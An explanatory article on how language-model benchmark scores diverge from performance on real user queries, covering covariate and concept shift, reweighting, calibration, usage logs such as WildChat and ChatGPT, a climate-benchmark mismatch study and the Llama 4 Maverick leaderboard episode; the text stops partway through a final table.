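# Distribution Shift Between Benchmark Evaluation and Real User Queries for Language Models

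## What a benchmark score assumes about the questions users will ask

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train, test or calibrate a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. It matters whenever someone chooses a language model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Users then ask the model different questions, in different words and for different purposes, and it may do better or worse on those than its score suggests.

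Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that a high score means little unless there is reason to believe that the benchmark gives a good estimate of performance on related real tasks, and he thinks such a reason is rare. He cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks in decisions about adopting or developing models. Most doubted that the scores were relevant to real work, because they could not relate the questions to their customers' needs. Their doubt is reasonable, but a buyer cannot tell from it how far off a score might be, or in which direction. Working that out requires an explicit definition of a score.

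### One model, two averages

Take a single model and let a(x) be its accuracy on a query x, meaning the probability that it answers x correctly. (It is a probability because most models pick their words partly at random, and can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next.) Let P be the query distribution of the benchmark: how often each kind of question, wording and context occurs in it. Let Q be the query distribution of user traffic. Then, summing over all queries x,

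benchmark score = Σ P(x) · a(x)

average for users = Σ Q(x) · a(x)

A leaderboard score is an average of the model's accuracy on each kind of question, weighted by how often the benchmark's makers happened to include that kind. Anyone who deploys the model wants the same accuracies weighted by how often users ask each kind of question.

Benchmarks often mix different kinds of questions in proportions that are odd from a user's point of view, as a survey of leaderboards in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) illustrates. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, yields one overall accuracy, which hides how unevenly a model performs across subjects. A law firm and a hospital would each rely heavily on a few of those subjects. BIG-bench averages over 204 tasks, many of them unusual by design. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between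 two models' answers, comes closer to weighting questions by use, but the weighting reflects what its own visitors ask.

### What users send

Outsiders can't easily observe Q because the companies that run chatbots hold the logs. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a dataset of 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, gathered between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were collected through two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Both were on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts machine-learning demonstrations, and anybody could use them without an account after agreeing to the publication of the transcripts.

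The collection illustrates how user queries can differ from benchmark questions in many ways at once, including topic and task. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier over a sample of 1,000 conversations. Of the English ones, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or writing help, 13.6% with a request for analysis or for the explanation of a decision, 6.7% with coding, 6.3% with a factual question and 6.1% with mathematics. About an eighth therefore opened with a request for a fact or a mathematical result, which an exam-style benchmark can mark right or wrong. For most of the others, a(x) has to stand for a grade from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

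Users also word their requests differently from benchmark questions. One WildChat user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which contains no question, and others mixed Chinese and English in one sentence. User messages averaged 296 tokens (word fragments), compared with 110 in Dolly, a collection of prompts by expert writers, and their lengths varied enormously. Requests can also come partway through a conversation. In WildChat, 41% of the exchanges had more than one turn, and one person went from asking whether it is wrong to feel depressed to asking for PHP code. WildChat's users had a plain text box, so the collection provides little evidence about requests in which a model also searches the web, opens files or runs programs. Access to such tools can change both the task and the chance of success.

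WildChat is a skewed sample of user traffic. Zhao and colleagues expect that the host site attracted people from the IT world, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity drew users with something to hide. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages. Analysts then exclude some of the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with the 478,498 English transcripts, removes immediate refusals and anything tagged adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and samples 100,000 of the rest. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, but discards everything from September 2024 on because of huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period. ChatGPT's own traffic differs from WildChat's. According to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages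 Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, writing has fallen from 36% to 24% of messages and information seeking has risen from 14% to 24%. These categories do not match WildChat's exactly, but the difference is large enough that neither source should be treated as a substitute for the other.

A deeper problem with writing down a single Q is that a user's second message depends on the model's first reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) raises this objection to probabilistic performance claims in general, arguing that specifying a distribution does nothing to ensure that future conversations will follow it. Comparing two models under one Q assumes that people would send both the same queries, which is a fair approximation for opening messages but may be a poor one by the fifth turn.

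### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which P and Q can differ. In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. "Cat" is still the right label for a cartoon cat, but the program's training data included no cartoons. For a language model, covariate shift might mean more questions about leases and fewer about organic chemistry.

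Concept shift occurs when the right answer to the same question changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the definitions of labels can change. With language models, the most common cause is the passage of time. "Who is the finance minister?" has a new answer once the minister is replaced, and an answer key written before then will mark the correct reply wrong. The right answer can also change with the user's needs. An explanation of inflation that works well for a ten-year-old would be a bad answer for a bond trader who asked the same question.

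Covariate shift leaves the benchmark's answer key valid, so its results can be reused with new weights, whereas concept shift invalidates the key. The distinction depends on what counts as part of the query. If x includes the date and the asker's age, both examples in the last paragraph become cases of covariate shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two sources of inputs do not fully overlap, because an input that occurs in only one source has no second answer to compare. Benchmarks and chat logs share hardly any queries word for word, so a claim that "the same question" has kept its answer always depends on someone's judgement about which questions are the same.

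### An example in numbers

Suppose a benchmark consists of 80% exam questions and 20% practical ones, while user traffic is 20% exam questions and 80% practical ones. Suppose also that the correct answer to a given question is the same in both settings, so that this is pure covariate shift, and that a model is as accurate on users' questions of each kind as on the benchmark's. Two models have the following accuracies.

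| | Exam questions | Practical questions | Benchmark (80/20) | Users (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 83% | 77% |

Model A's benchmark score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88, and its average for users is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67. The same calculations for model B give 83 and 77. A scores five points higher than B on the benchmark but ten points lower for users, though neither model has changed.

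Each model's score falls by the change in the mix multiplied by the difference between its two accuracies, which is 0.6 × 35 = 21 points for A and 0.6 × 10 = 6 points for B. A model that was equally accurate on every kind of question would not fall. If e is the share of exam questions, A's lead over B is 25e − 15 points, which reaches zero at e = 0.6. A buyer choosing between these two models therefore needs to know only whether exam questions make up more or less than 60% of the traffic, and does not need to know Q precisely.

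Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a general version of this for question difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance one would have to move the benchmark's questions along the scale to reproduce the target mix, and L the steepest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. The benchmark must rank the two models correctly if the lead under the target mix is larger than L × W, but may reverse them if the lead is smaller. They then estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks based on which models solved them. Their target was an even spread over all difficulties, which they defend as the neutral choice when nobody knows the real mix. W was at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, with ScienceQA highest at 0.178. This is good evidence that benchmarks weight difficulty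 unevenly, but it doesn't measure how far they are from actual user traffic, which Sun and colleagues advise users to check for their own case.

#### Why error bars do not help

Careful evaluators report a margin of error with a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Under this assumption, if answers are marked right or wrong, a score s on n questions has the usual standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). Model A's score of 88% on 1,000 questions therefore has a standard error of about one point and a 95% interval of about 86% to 90%. Its average among users, 67%, is far outside that interval.

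The formula is correct, but the interval estimates the mean score over an unseen population of questions with the same mix as the benchmark. With 100,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points and the interval would still contain 88. The buyer would not have found the problem with a significance test either, because A's five-point lead is more than three times its standard error, even if we treat the two scores as independent.

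Error bars help show which gaps between models could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. When questions come in related groups, the plain formula can greatly understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller's corrected standard error was three times the plain one. Publishing the questions creates a further problem, because if a model has seen them in training, its score overstates its accuracy even on new questions of the same kind. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 65% on public physics questions and 26% on newly generated ones, and he attributes the gap to such exposure.

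#### How large the gap can get

Under covariate shift, the gap between a model's average accuracy under P and under Q can't exceed the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of queries. In the example, that set is the exam questions, with probability 0.8 under P and 0.2 under Q, so the distance is 0.6. The accuracy gap is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) · a(x). Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the model is always right where P exceeds Q and always wrong elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation distance. A model with 100% accuracy on exam questions and 0% on practical ones would therefore drop from 80% to 20%. Model A's accuracies on the two kinds of question are 35 points apart, so it loses 35% of that 60-point maximum.

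This bound is standard in domain adaptation, but *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls it over-pessimistic because it allows a model's errors to fall on any set of inputs, however contrived. The bound has a simpler weakness for language models. Hardly any users type a benchmark question verbatim, so the distance between P and Q is close to 1 when one compares them query by query, and the bound rules out almost nothing. It becomes useful only after one groups queries into kinds and assumes that accuracy within each kind carries over from the benchmark to real use. Under concept shift, the distance would also have to account for differences in the answers.

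#### Giving the questions new weights

The obvious correction relies on the same assumption. It weights each benchmark question by its kind's share of user questions divided by that kind's share of the benchmark, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for exam questions and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for practical ones. The weighted scores are 67 and 77, as they should be. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive such deployment-weighted scores for any attribute of the questions, but their experiments test a different part of their method, estimating accuracy within each group.

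Reweighting increases the margin of error. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 200 practical ones now carry four fifths of the weight, and A's margin of error grows from two points to more than five. Reweighting also fails where the benchmark has no questions of a kind that users ask. Sun and colleagues found stretches of the difficulty scale with no questions in them, and the widest in AIME24, a 30-question mathematics set, covered 18% of the scale. The assumption about kinds can also be false. If users phrase their practical questions more loosely than the benchmark does, 60% may be the wrong figure for A. Fodor reports that ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers to certain questions when researchers reworded them. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

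#### Stated confidence

Suppose model A states 88% confidence in every answer. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Model A is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, where it is right 88% of the time. On users' questions it is right 67% of the time, so it is overconfident by 21 points.

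A's calibration was already flawed on the benchmark. A was underconfident by 7 points on exam questions and overconfident by 28 on practical ones, and these errors cancelled out because there were four exam questions for every practical one. Had A stated 95% confidence on exam questions and 60% on practical ones, it would have been calibrated under both mixes, and under any other mix of the two. Changing the proportions breaks calibration that holds only on average, but not calibration that holds within each kind of question.

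### Kinds of uncertainty

To state 60% on the practical questions, A needs some signal that they are harder for it. An uncertainty score is a number computed for one answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, a survey by Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), sets out the three traditional categories of reasons an answer can be doubtful.

Data uncertainty arises when the question itself is noisy or allows several answers, and more training can't remove it. Beigi and colleagues give the example of asking for the exact weight of a watermelon. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and more training data would reduce it. For example, a model trained on only three pages about a village has high model uncertainty when answering questions about that village. Distributional uncertainty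 arises when an input is unlike the training data. A common example is a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that is then given a picture of a bird. It may well label the bird a cat with high confidence, so high confidence doesn't prove that an input resembles the training data.

Beigi and colleagues think these three kinds of uncertainty only partly cover language models, since human annotators and the back-and-forth with users add others. They also reviewed four families of methods for estimating uncertainty in language models and judged that all produce a confidence score but none identifies the source of the uncertainty. The three kinds are easy to tell apart in words, but existing methods return numbers that mix them together, and separating them formally takes special constructions such as Prior Networks.

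A person deploying model A can be unsure of three further things, each of which calls for different evidence. The first is the model's average accuracy across user queries, which they can estimate by grading a sample of real traffic or by reweighting the benchmark results. The second is whether a particular answer is correct. Even an exact average of 67% does not identify which answers are wrong, so this calls for an uncertainty score for each answer. The third is whether a query is of a kind unfamiliar to the model, which depends only on the input and can be checked before the model answers. The model may still answer an unfamiliar query correctly, and it may get a familiar one wrong, for instance when its training text repeats a popular misconception.

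### Far from the benchmark, or far from the training data

"Unfamiliar" and "shift" both need a reference point, and for a language model there are at least four.

| Reference set | What it is | What becomes doubtful when a query is far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The mass of text from which the model learned to predict words | Whether the model has the knowledge |
| Post-training prompts | Example requests with which developers taught it to act as an assistant | Whether it handles this form of request well |
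| Benchmark | The questions behind the published score | Whether the score applies |
| Calibration set | Labelled examples used to turn uncertainty scores into thresholds or probabilities | Whether the stated confidence or the threshold still holds |

A query's distance from the benchmark is not a measure of how likely the model is to fail on it, because failure also depends on what the model saw in training. Outsiders can read the benchmark, and whoever built the calibration set can read that, but Beigi and colleagues note that the training data are often inaccessible. A question about unblocking a sink resembles nothing in a benchmark of university exams, so the exam score is little help in predicting how well the model will answer it. The model will probably do well, though, because the web is full of advice on sinks. An exam question about a tax law that parliament passed last month looks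 just like the benchmark, but the model may never have seen a word about the law.

WildChat conversations have been used both to train a model and to build a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on early WildChat conversations. The resulting chatbot, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-bench, a set of test prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, against 6.26 for Meta's own chat version. They also held back 14,743 conversations for a new benchmark, WildBench. A misspelt request from the WildChat logs is very different from the questions in MMLU, similar to those in WildBench, and very similar to WildLlama's training data.

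## Climate benchmarks compared with the climate questions people ask

To measure how much a benchmark's mix of questions differs from what users ask, researchers have to classify both sets under one scheme and count the questions of each type. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) does this for questions about climate change. The benchmark it examines consists mostly of short factual questions about atmospheric science. People who ask chatbots about climate change more often want help with policy, energy or a piece of writing, and they usually need an explanation or a list.

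### Collecting and sorting the questions

Liu and colleagues collected 1,706 user queries from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, both public logs of chatbot conversations. Another 3,033 came from ClimateQ&A, a set of questions that members of the French public asked a chatbot specialising in climate. The researchers used a language model to remove conversations unrelated to climate change from the two logs. They kept only the first message of each conversation because it best shows what the person originally wanted.

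The benchmark was ClimaQA, which has 540 questions annotated by experts and 2,543 purely synthetic ones. Language models wrote both sets of graduate-level questions from textbooks, in multiple-choice, fill-in-the-gap and free-form formats.

A language model then labelled every question by topic, by the user's intent and by the form a good answer would take. It labelled "What is the Global Warming Potential of R-454C?", a question put to the chatbot ClimateQ&A, as greenhouse gases, fact lookup and a single value. Another user asked the chatbot whether nuclear power can be sustainable given its radioactive waste, and the model labelled that question as energy transition, causal reasoning and a concise paragraph. Liu and colleagues set the 29 intents and 29 forms in advance but derived the topics from the texts. A model proposed 10,730 topic labels, models merged the near-synonyms in six separate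 runs, and the researchers condensed the results by hand into 25 topics.

A question could have up to three labels of each kind, ranked by relevance. When it had three, they were given weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, in that order. Adding up the weights gives each label's share of a dataset, such as the share pᵢ of topic i. The researchers compared two datasets, with shares p and q, using cosine similarity, Σ pᵢqᵢ / √(Σ pᵢ² · Σ qᵢ²), which is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they have no topic in common.

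### The shares on each side

The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes is about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than in the user queries. Climate policy, governance and finance account for about 15% of the queries in each user source and almost none of ClimaQA. About 60% of ClimaQA's questions are fact lookups, roughly 40 points more than among user queries. Users more often want general advice or help with practical documents such as emails and reports. ClimaQA's questions call for a value, a brief statement or a choice between options, while users' questions mostly call for paragraphs or lists. The largest gap for any one answer format is 37 points.

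The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only the questions about atmospheric science on both sides. The difference in topic therefore doesn't fully explain them, although questions about cloud physics may lend themselves to short factual answers. Reweighting ClimaQA's questions by topic would leave much of the mismatch in place.

The labels are imperfect. Six people labelled samples from a set of 150 texts, and the overlap between their labels and the model's (labels in common divided by all labels that either gave) averaged 0.71 for topic, 0.74 for intent and 0.78 for form. That check used only the broad categories, so small differences between the 25 topics deserve little trust, but a 63-point difference is too large to be labelling noise. A greater weakness is that the comparison includes only one benchmark, ClimaQA. Liu and colleagues chose it because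 there are few other well-curated benchmarks for language models in this field, but it was designed to test graduate-level climate science, so one would expect it to lean towards science.

Liu and colleagues also looked for existing texts that better match the topics users ask about. The best match was the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its topic similarity was 0.84 to WildChat, 0.82 to LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.86 to ClimateQ&A and 0.88 to a set of 1,023 questions from climate forums on Reddit. AR6 matches well because it covers impacts, adaptation and mitigation as well as the physical science, though it has much less than Reddit on public awareness and communication. They recommend drawing benchmark questions from it. This would correct only the topics, since a benchmark could still delete one word from each AR6 paragraph and ask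 for the missing word, which would test fact lookup as much as before.

### Uses without a benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for a similar mismatch across all kinds of use. They started from job tasks in a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and grouped the tasks that ChatGPT could speed up most into six capabilities. They then examined four million prompts to Claude that Anthropic, its developer, had matched to a US government list of job tasks. They assigned each of the 100 most common tasks, which accounted for just over half of the prompts, to one or more of the six capabilities. Many tasks involve several capabilities, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

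| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Existing benchmark closest to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing section |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

"None" means that Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark that explicitly tests the capability. This is somewhat too strong for reviewing work. They count correcting software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing, and SWE-bench, which has models fix bugs in real software projects, surely tests some of that. The gap is clearer for requests such as commenting on the tone of an email or, under data structuring, converting a reference list from one citation style to another.

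Benchmark makers tend to keep the questions they can grade, which explains part of the pattern. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of how-to instructions because users often ask for them. Of 140,000 web tutorials, 70% yielded steps that passed simple checks, but only 24% also passed a further filter. This filter removed procedures that depend on a particular company or product, involve clicking through a website or app, or have open-ended creative goals. These exclusions are sensible, since menus change and nobody can verify the steps without the app, but they also remove questions such as how to change a setting on a phone.

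#### Concepts inside the model

Comparisons like these can find only the gaps that the researchers' categories allow for. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its categories from a language model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents this activity as a small number of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one concept, and a language model labels it.

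To measure how well a benchmark covers a concept, they averaged the feature's activity over the words of each question and added up these averages across all the questions. They then divided this total by the same total for the average concept, so a coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark. Across ten benchmarks, using the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, they found 314 concepts (about 1%) with practically no coverage. These included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and an assistant's explanation of why it needs more information. English Premier League football was one of the best-covered concepts.

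Some of the missing concepts describe what an assistant does in its replies. The method measures activity on the benchmark's input text, where such replies would seldom appear, so the method itself may partly explain those gaps. On SWE-bench, the features for compilation and computer security had some of the lowest coverage. This finding is easier to check independently, since none of the twelve software projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool.

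The method can't detect a gap for a concept the model has no feature for. It also doesn't measure demand, because it compares benchmarks with what a model represents. Users may hardly ever raise some of the 314 concepts, and estimating how often they do requires user logs.

### Skewed logs

WildChat is a skewed sample, so these findings may not hold for all chatbot users. Liu and colleagues also report that English speakers dominate their user data. The best check is the usage data that OpenAI publishes about ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations, dated May 2024 to mid-2025. Language models classified the messages, and no person read them. Chang and colleagues then applied the same classification scheme to the two public logs. The table shows each type's share of conversations.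 The last row combines the nine types that are below 5% in every source.

| Type of query | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 8.7% | 13.5% | 18.3% |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 13.2% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 7.0% | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| How-to advice | 3.4% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Personal writing or communication | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
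| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Translation | 6.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Computer programming | 8.8% | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| Creating an image | 6.1% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Other or unknown | 5.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Generating an argument or summary | 5.5% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 8.1% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Writing fiction | 6.0% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.2% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
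| Nine other types | 11.3% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

The public logs contain two to three times as much programming as ChatGPT's traffic and at least four times as much fiction, but only about a fifth to a quarter as many questions about health and self-care. Chang and colleagues attribute the skew to the open public websites the logs came from, and treat the ChatGPT figures as the better guide to real use.

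The total variation distance between two mixes measures how much they differ. Over all 23 types, it is about 0.32 between ChatGPT and either public log, and 0.26 between the two logs. Between ClimaQA and the climate queries, it is at least 0.63, because the share of atmospheric science alone differs by that much. The comparison is rough because the ClimaQA distance uses different categories from the others, but it suggests that the logs are much closer to ChatGPT's traffic than ClimaQA is to the logs.

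The skew does affect the finding on fact lookup. ChatGPT's users ask for specific information about twice as often as WildChat's, so WildChat probably makes the gap between benchmark and users look wider than it is. ClimateQ&A offers a stricter comparison, because its users came to a specialised tool for information about climate. About 24% of their questions were fact lookups, still far below ClimaQA's 60%. The finding on topics is more robust, because the three user sources have topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another even though they attracted different people.

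The lack of a benchmark for reviewing work, which Miller and Tang identified, also affects ordinary users, though 58.9% greatly overstates the share of their traffic involved. Miller and Tang acknowledge that developers are heavily over-represented in the Claude prompts. According to Chatterji and colleagues, programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Yet editing and critiquing the user's own text is ChatGPT's second most common use, at 10.6%.

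OpenAI's data also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who said they were under 18 and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. *From asking to doing* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, still lists practical guidance, writing and information seeking as the leading uses. It puts images and other media at 7.8% of messages, a share that a text-only benchmark cannot represent.

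### From a difference in mix to a difference in accuracy

Liu and colleagues show that user queries differ from benchmark queries, but they did not test how well any model answers them. Suppose fact lookups make up 60% of a benchmark and 20% of user queries, and a model's accuracy on fact lookups, and on all other questions taken together, is the same in both. A model that gets 90% of fact lookups and 70% of other questions right would score 82% on the benchmark and 74% on user queries. If those accuracies were swapped, it would score 78% on the benchmark and 86% on user queries.

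Knowing the mix alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a benchmark score is too high or too low, or by how much. A model may well answer a question about carbon taxes, which is far from anything in ClimaQA, better than one about cloud droplets. Accuracy can differ widely between kinds of question. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which accuracy ranged from 27% to 74% by topic and was 54% overall.

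They also calculated a model's accuracy for each concept by averaging its scores on benchmark questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. Llama 3.1 8B did worst on concepts such as politely refusing a request and formatting historical dates. They caution that low accuracy may only mean that the concept tends to occur in hard questions. If no benchmark question activates a concept, the model's accuracy on it is undefined, and someone has to collect and grade new examples to measure it.

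## Llama 4 Maverick and the choice of a model by leaderboard rank

A high rank on Chatbot Arena can mislead a buyer, even though the site seems to avoid the problem of unrealistic test questions by having visitors write the prompts and judge the answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a rating that a different version of the model had earned.

Meta released Maverick on April 5. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), mentions "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (formerly Chatbot Arena and, since January 2026, Arena). This version was different from the one people could download. It ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the news report *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

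After users began to ask questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles (votes between two models' answers) on April 8. It wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to change its policies and test the downloadable version. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By April 11 the downloadable version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models above it.

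Both versions answered prompts from the same site, and the same kind of voter judged them, so the 30-place difference came from a change of model, not a change in the queries. The difference doesn't show whether people elsewhere would also have liked the experimental version. That depends on what an Arena rating averages over and how developers can raise it.

### How votes become a rating

The two models in a battle are unnamed, and the visitor picks one answer or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method for estimating skill from paired contests that is also common in sports. It gives each model a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B is

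1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 17 points means winning 52% of battles, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how the ratings are fitted to make the recorded wins and losses as probable as possible. Two models can be compared even if they never faced each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C.

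This works well if A's advantage over B is the same on every prompt. Otherwise the rating is a kind of average over the prompts visitors sent, and it can go wrong when that mix changes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only a 20% chance on the second. Battles moved gradually from the first kind to the second. When D left halfway through, the four models finished in a different order than when D stayed, because D's old results still counted but it missed the later battles, where it would have done better. On the real site, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models named only 47.

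Arena's visitors differ from typical chatbot users. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% were about software development and AI, while programming makes up a far smaller share of ChatGPT's traffic. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them, which mostly adds noise to the ratings. Singh and colleagues note that the site also cut prompts off at 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents.

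### Picking the best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues audited records of two million battles involving models from 42 developers. They traced anonymous models to their makers using battles they had collected from the site, and found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs had none. A developer could see all the scores and publish only the best one.

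Testing several variants and publishing only the highest score raises that score even if the variants are identical. Suppose Meta had submitted 27 copies of one model with a true rating of 1,300, and random variation in the votes gave each copy's score a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 27 scores would average about 1,310, because the maximum of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. As the winning copy received new votes, its score would drift back towards 1,300.

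Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the original version of this simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real battles, the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points. The 5-point standard deviation in the example would give 50 copies the same gain. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants, unless each had very few votes.

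*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, objects that the simulation mixes up real differences between variants with luck in the votes. If the variants differ in quality, a developer who picks the best one has found a better model, and benchmarks are meant to help with that. Only the advantage a variant gets from luck is a bias, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could be due to chance, as Arena replied. But a developer who can choose which score to publish will still pick the 1,069 and gain four places by luck. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with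 nine models between them.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles. Arena has since become a business with $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena does have the better argument, though, about the size of the luck effect. A model whose score is inflated by 10 or 20 points can fall several places when new votes arrive, but the published battles suggest that Maverick's high rank had more to do with how Meta tuned it than with luck.

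### Tuning to the people who vote

Arena's defence doesn't address buyers whose users differ from Arena's visitors. A variant's score depends on its general quality, how well it suits the site's prompts and voters, and luck. Suppose 27 variants have the same general quality, fit to the site varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck again has a standard deviation of 5. The best variant will then score about 22 points above the average, 18 from fit and 4 from luck. Collecting new votes removes only the part due to luck. The 18 points from fit carry over to a buyer whose users resemble Arena's visitors, but may not help at all if the users have quite different needs.

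Training on data from the site can raise this fit more than choosing among finished variants can. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on MMLU.

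| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

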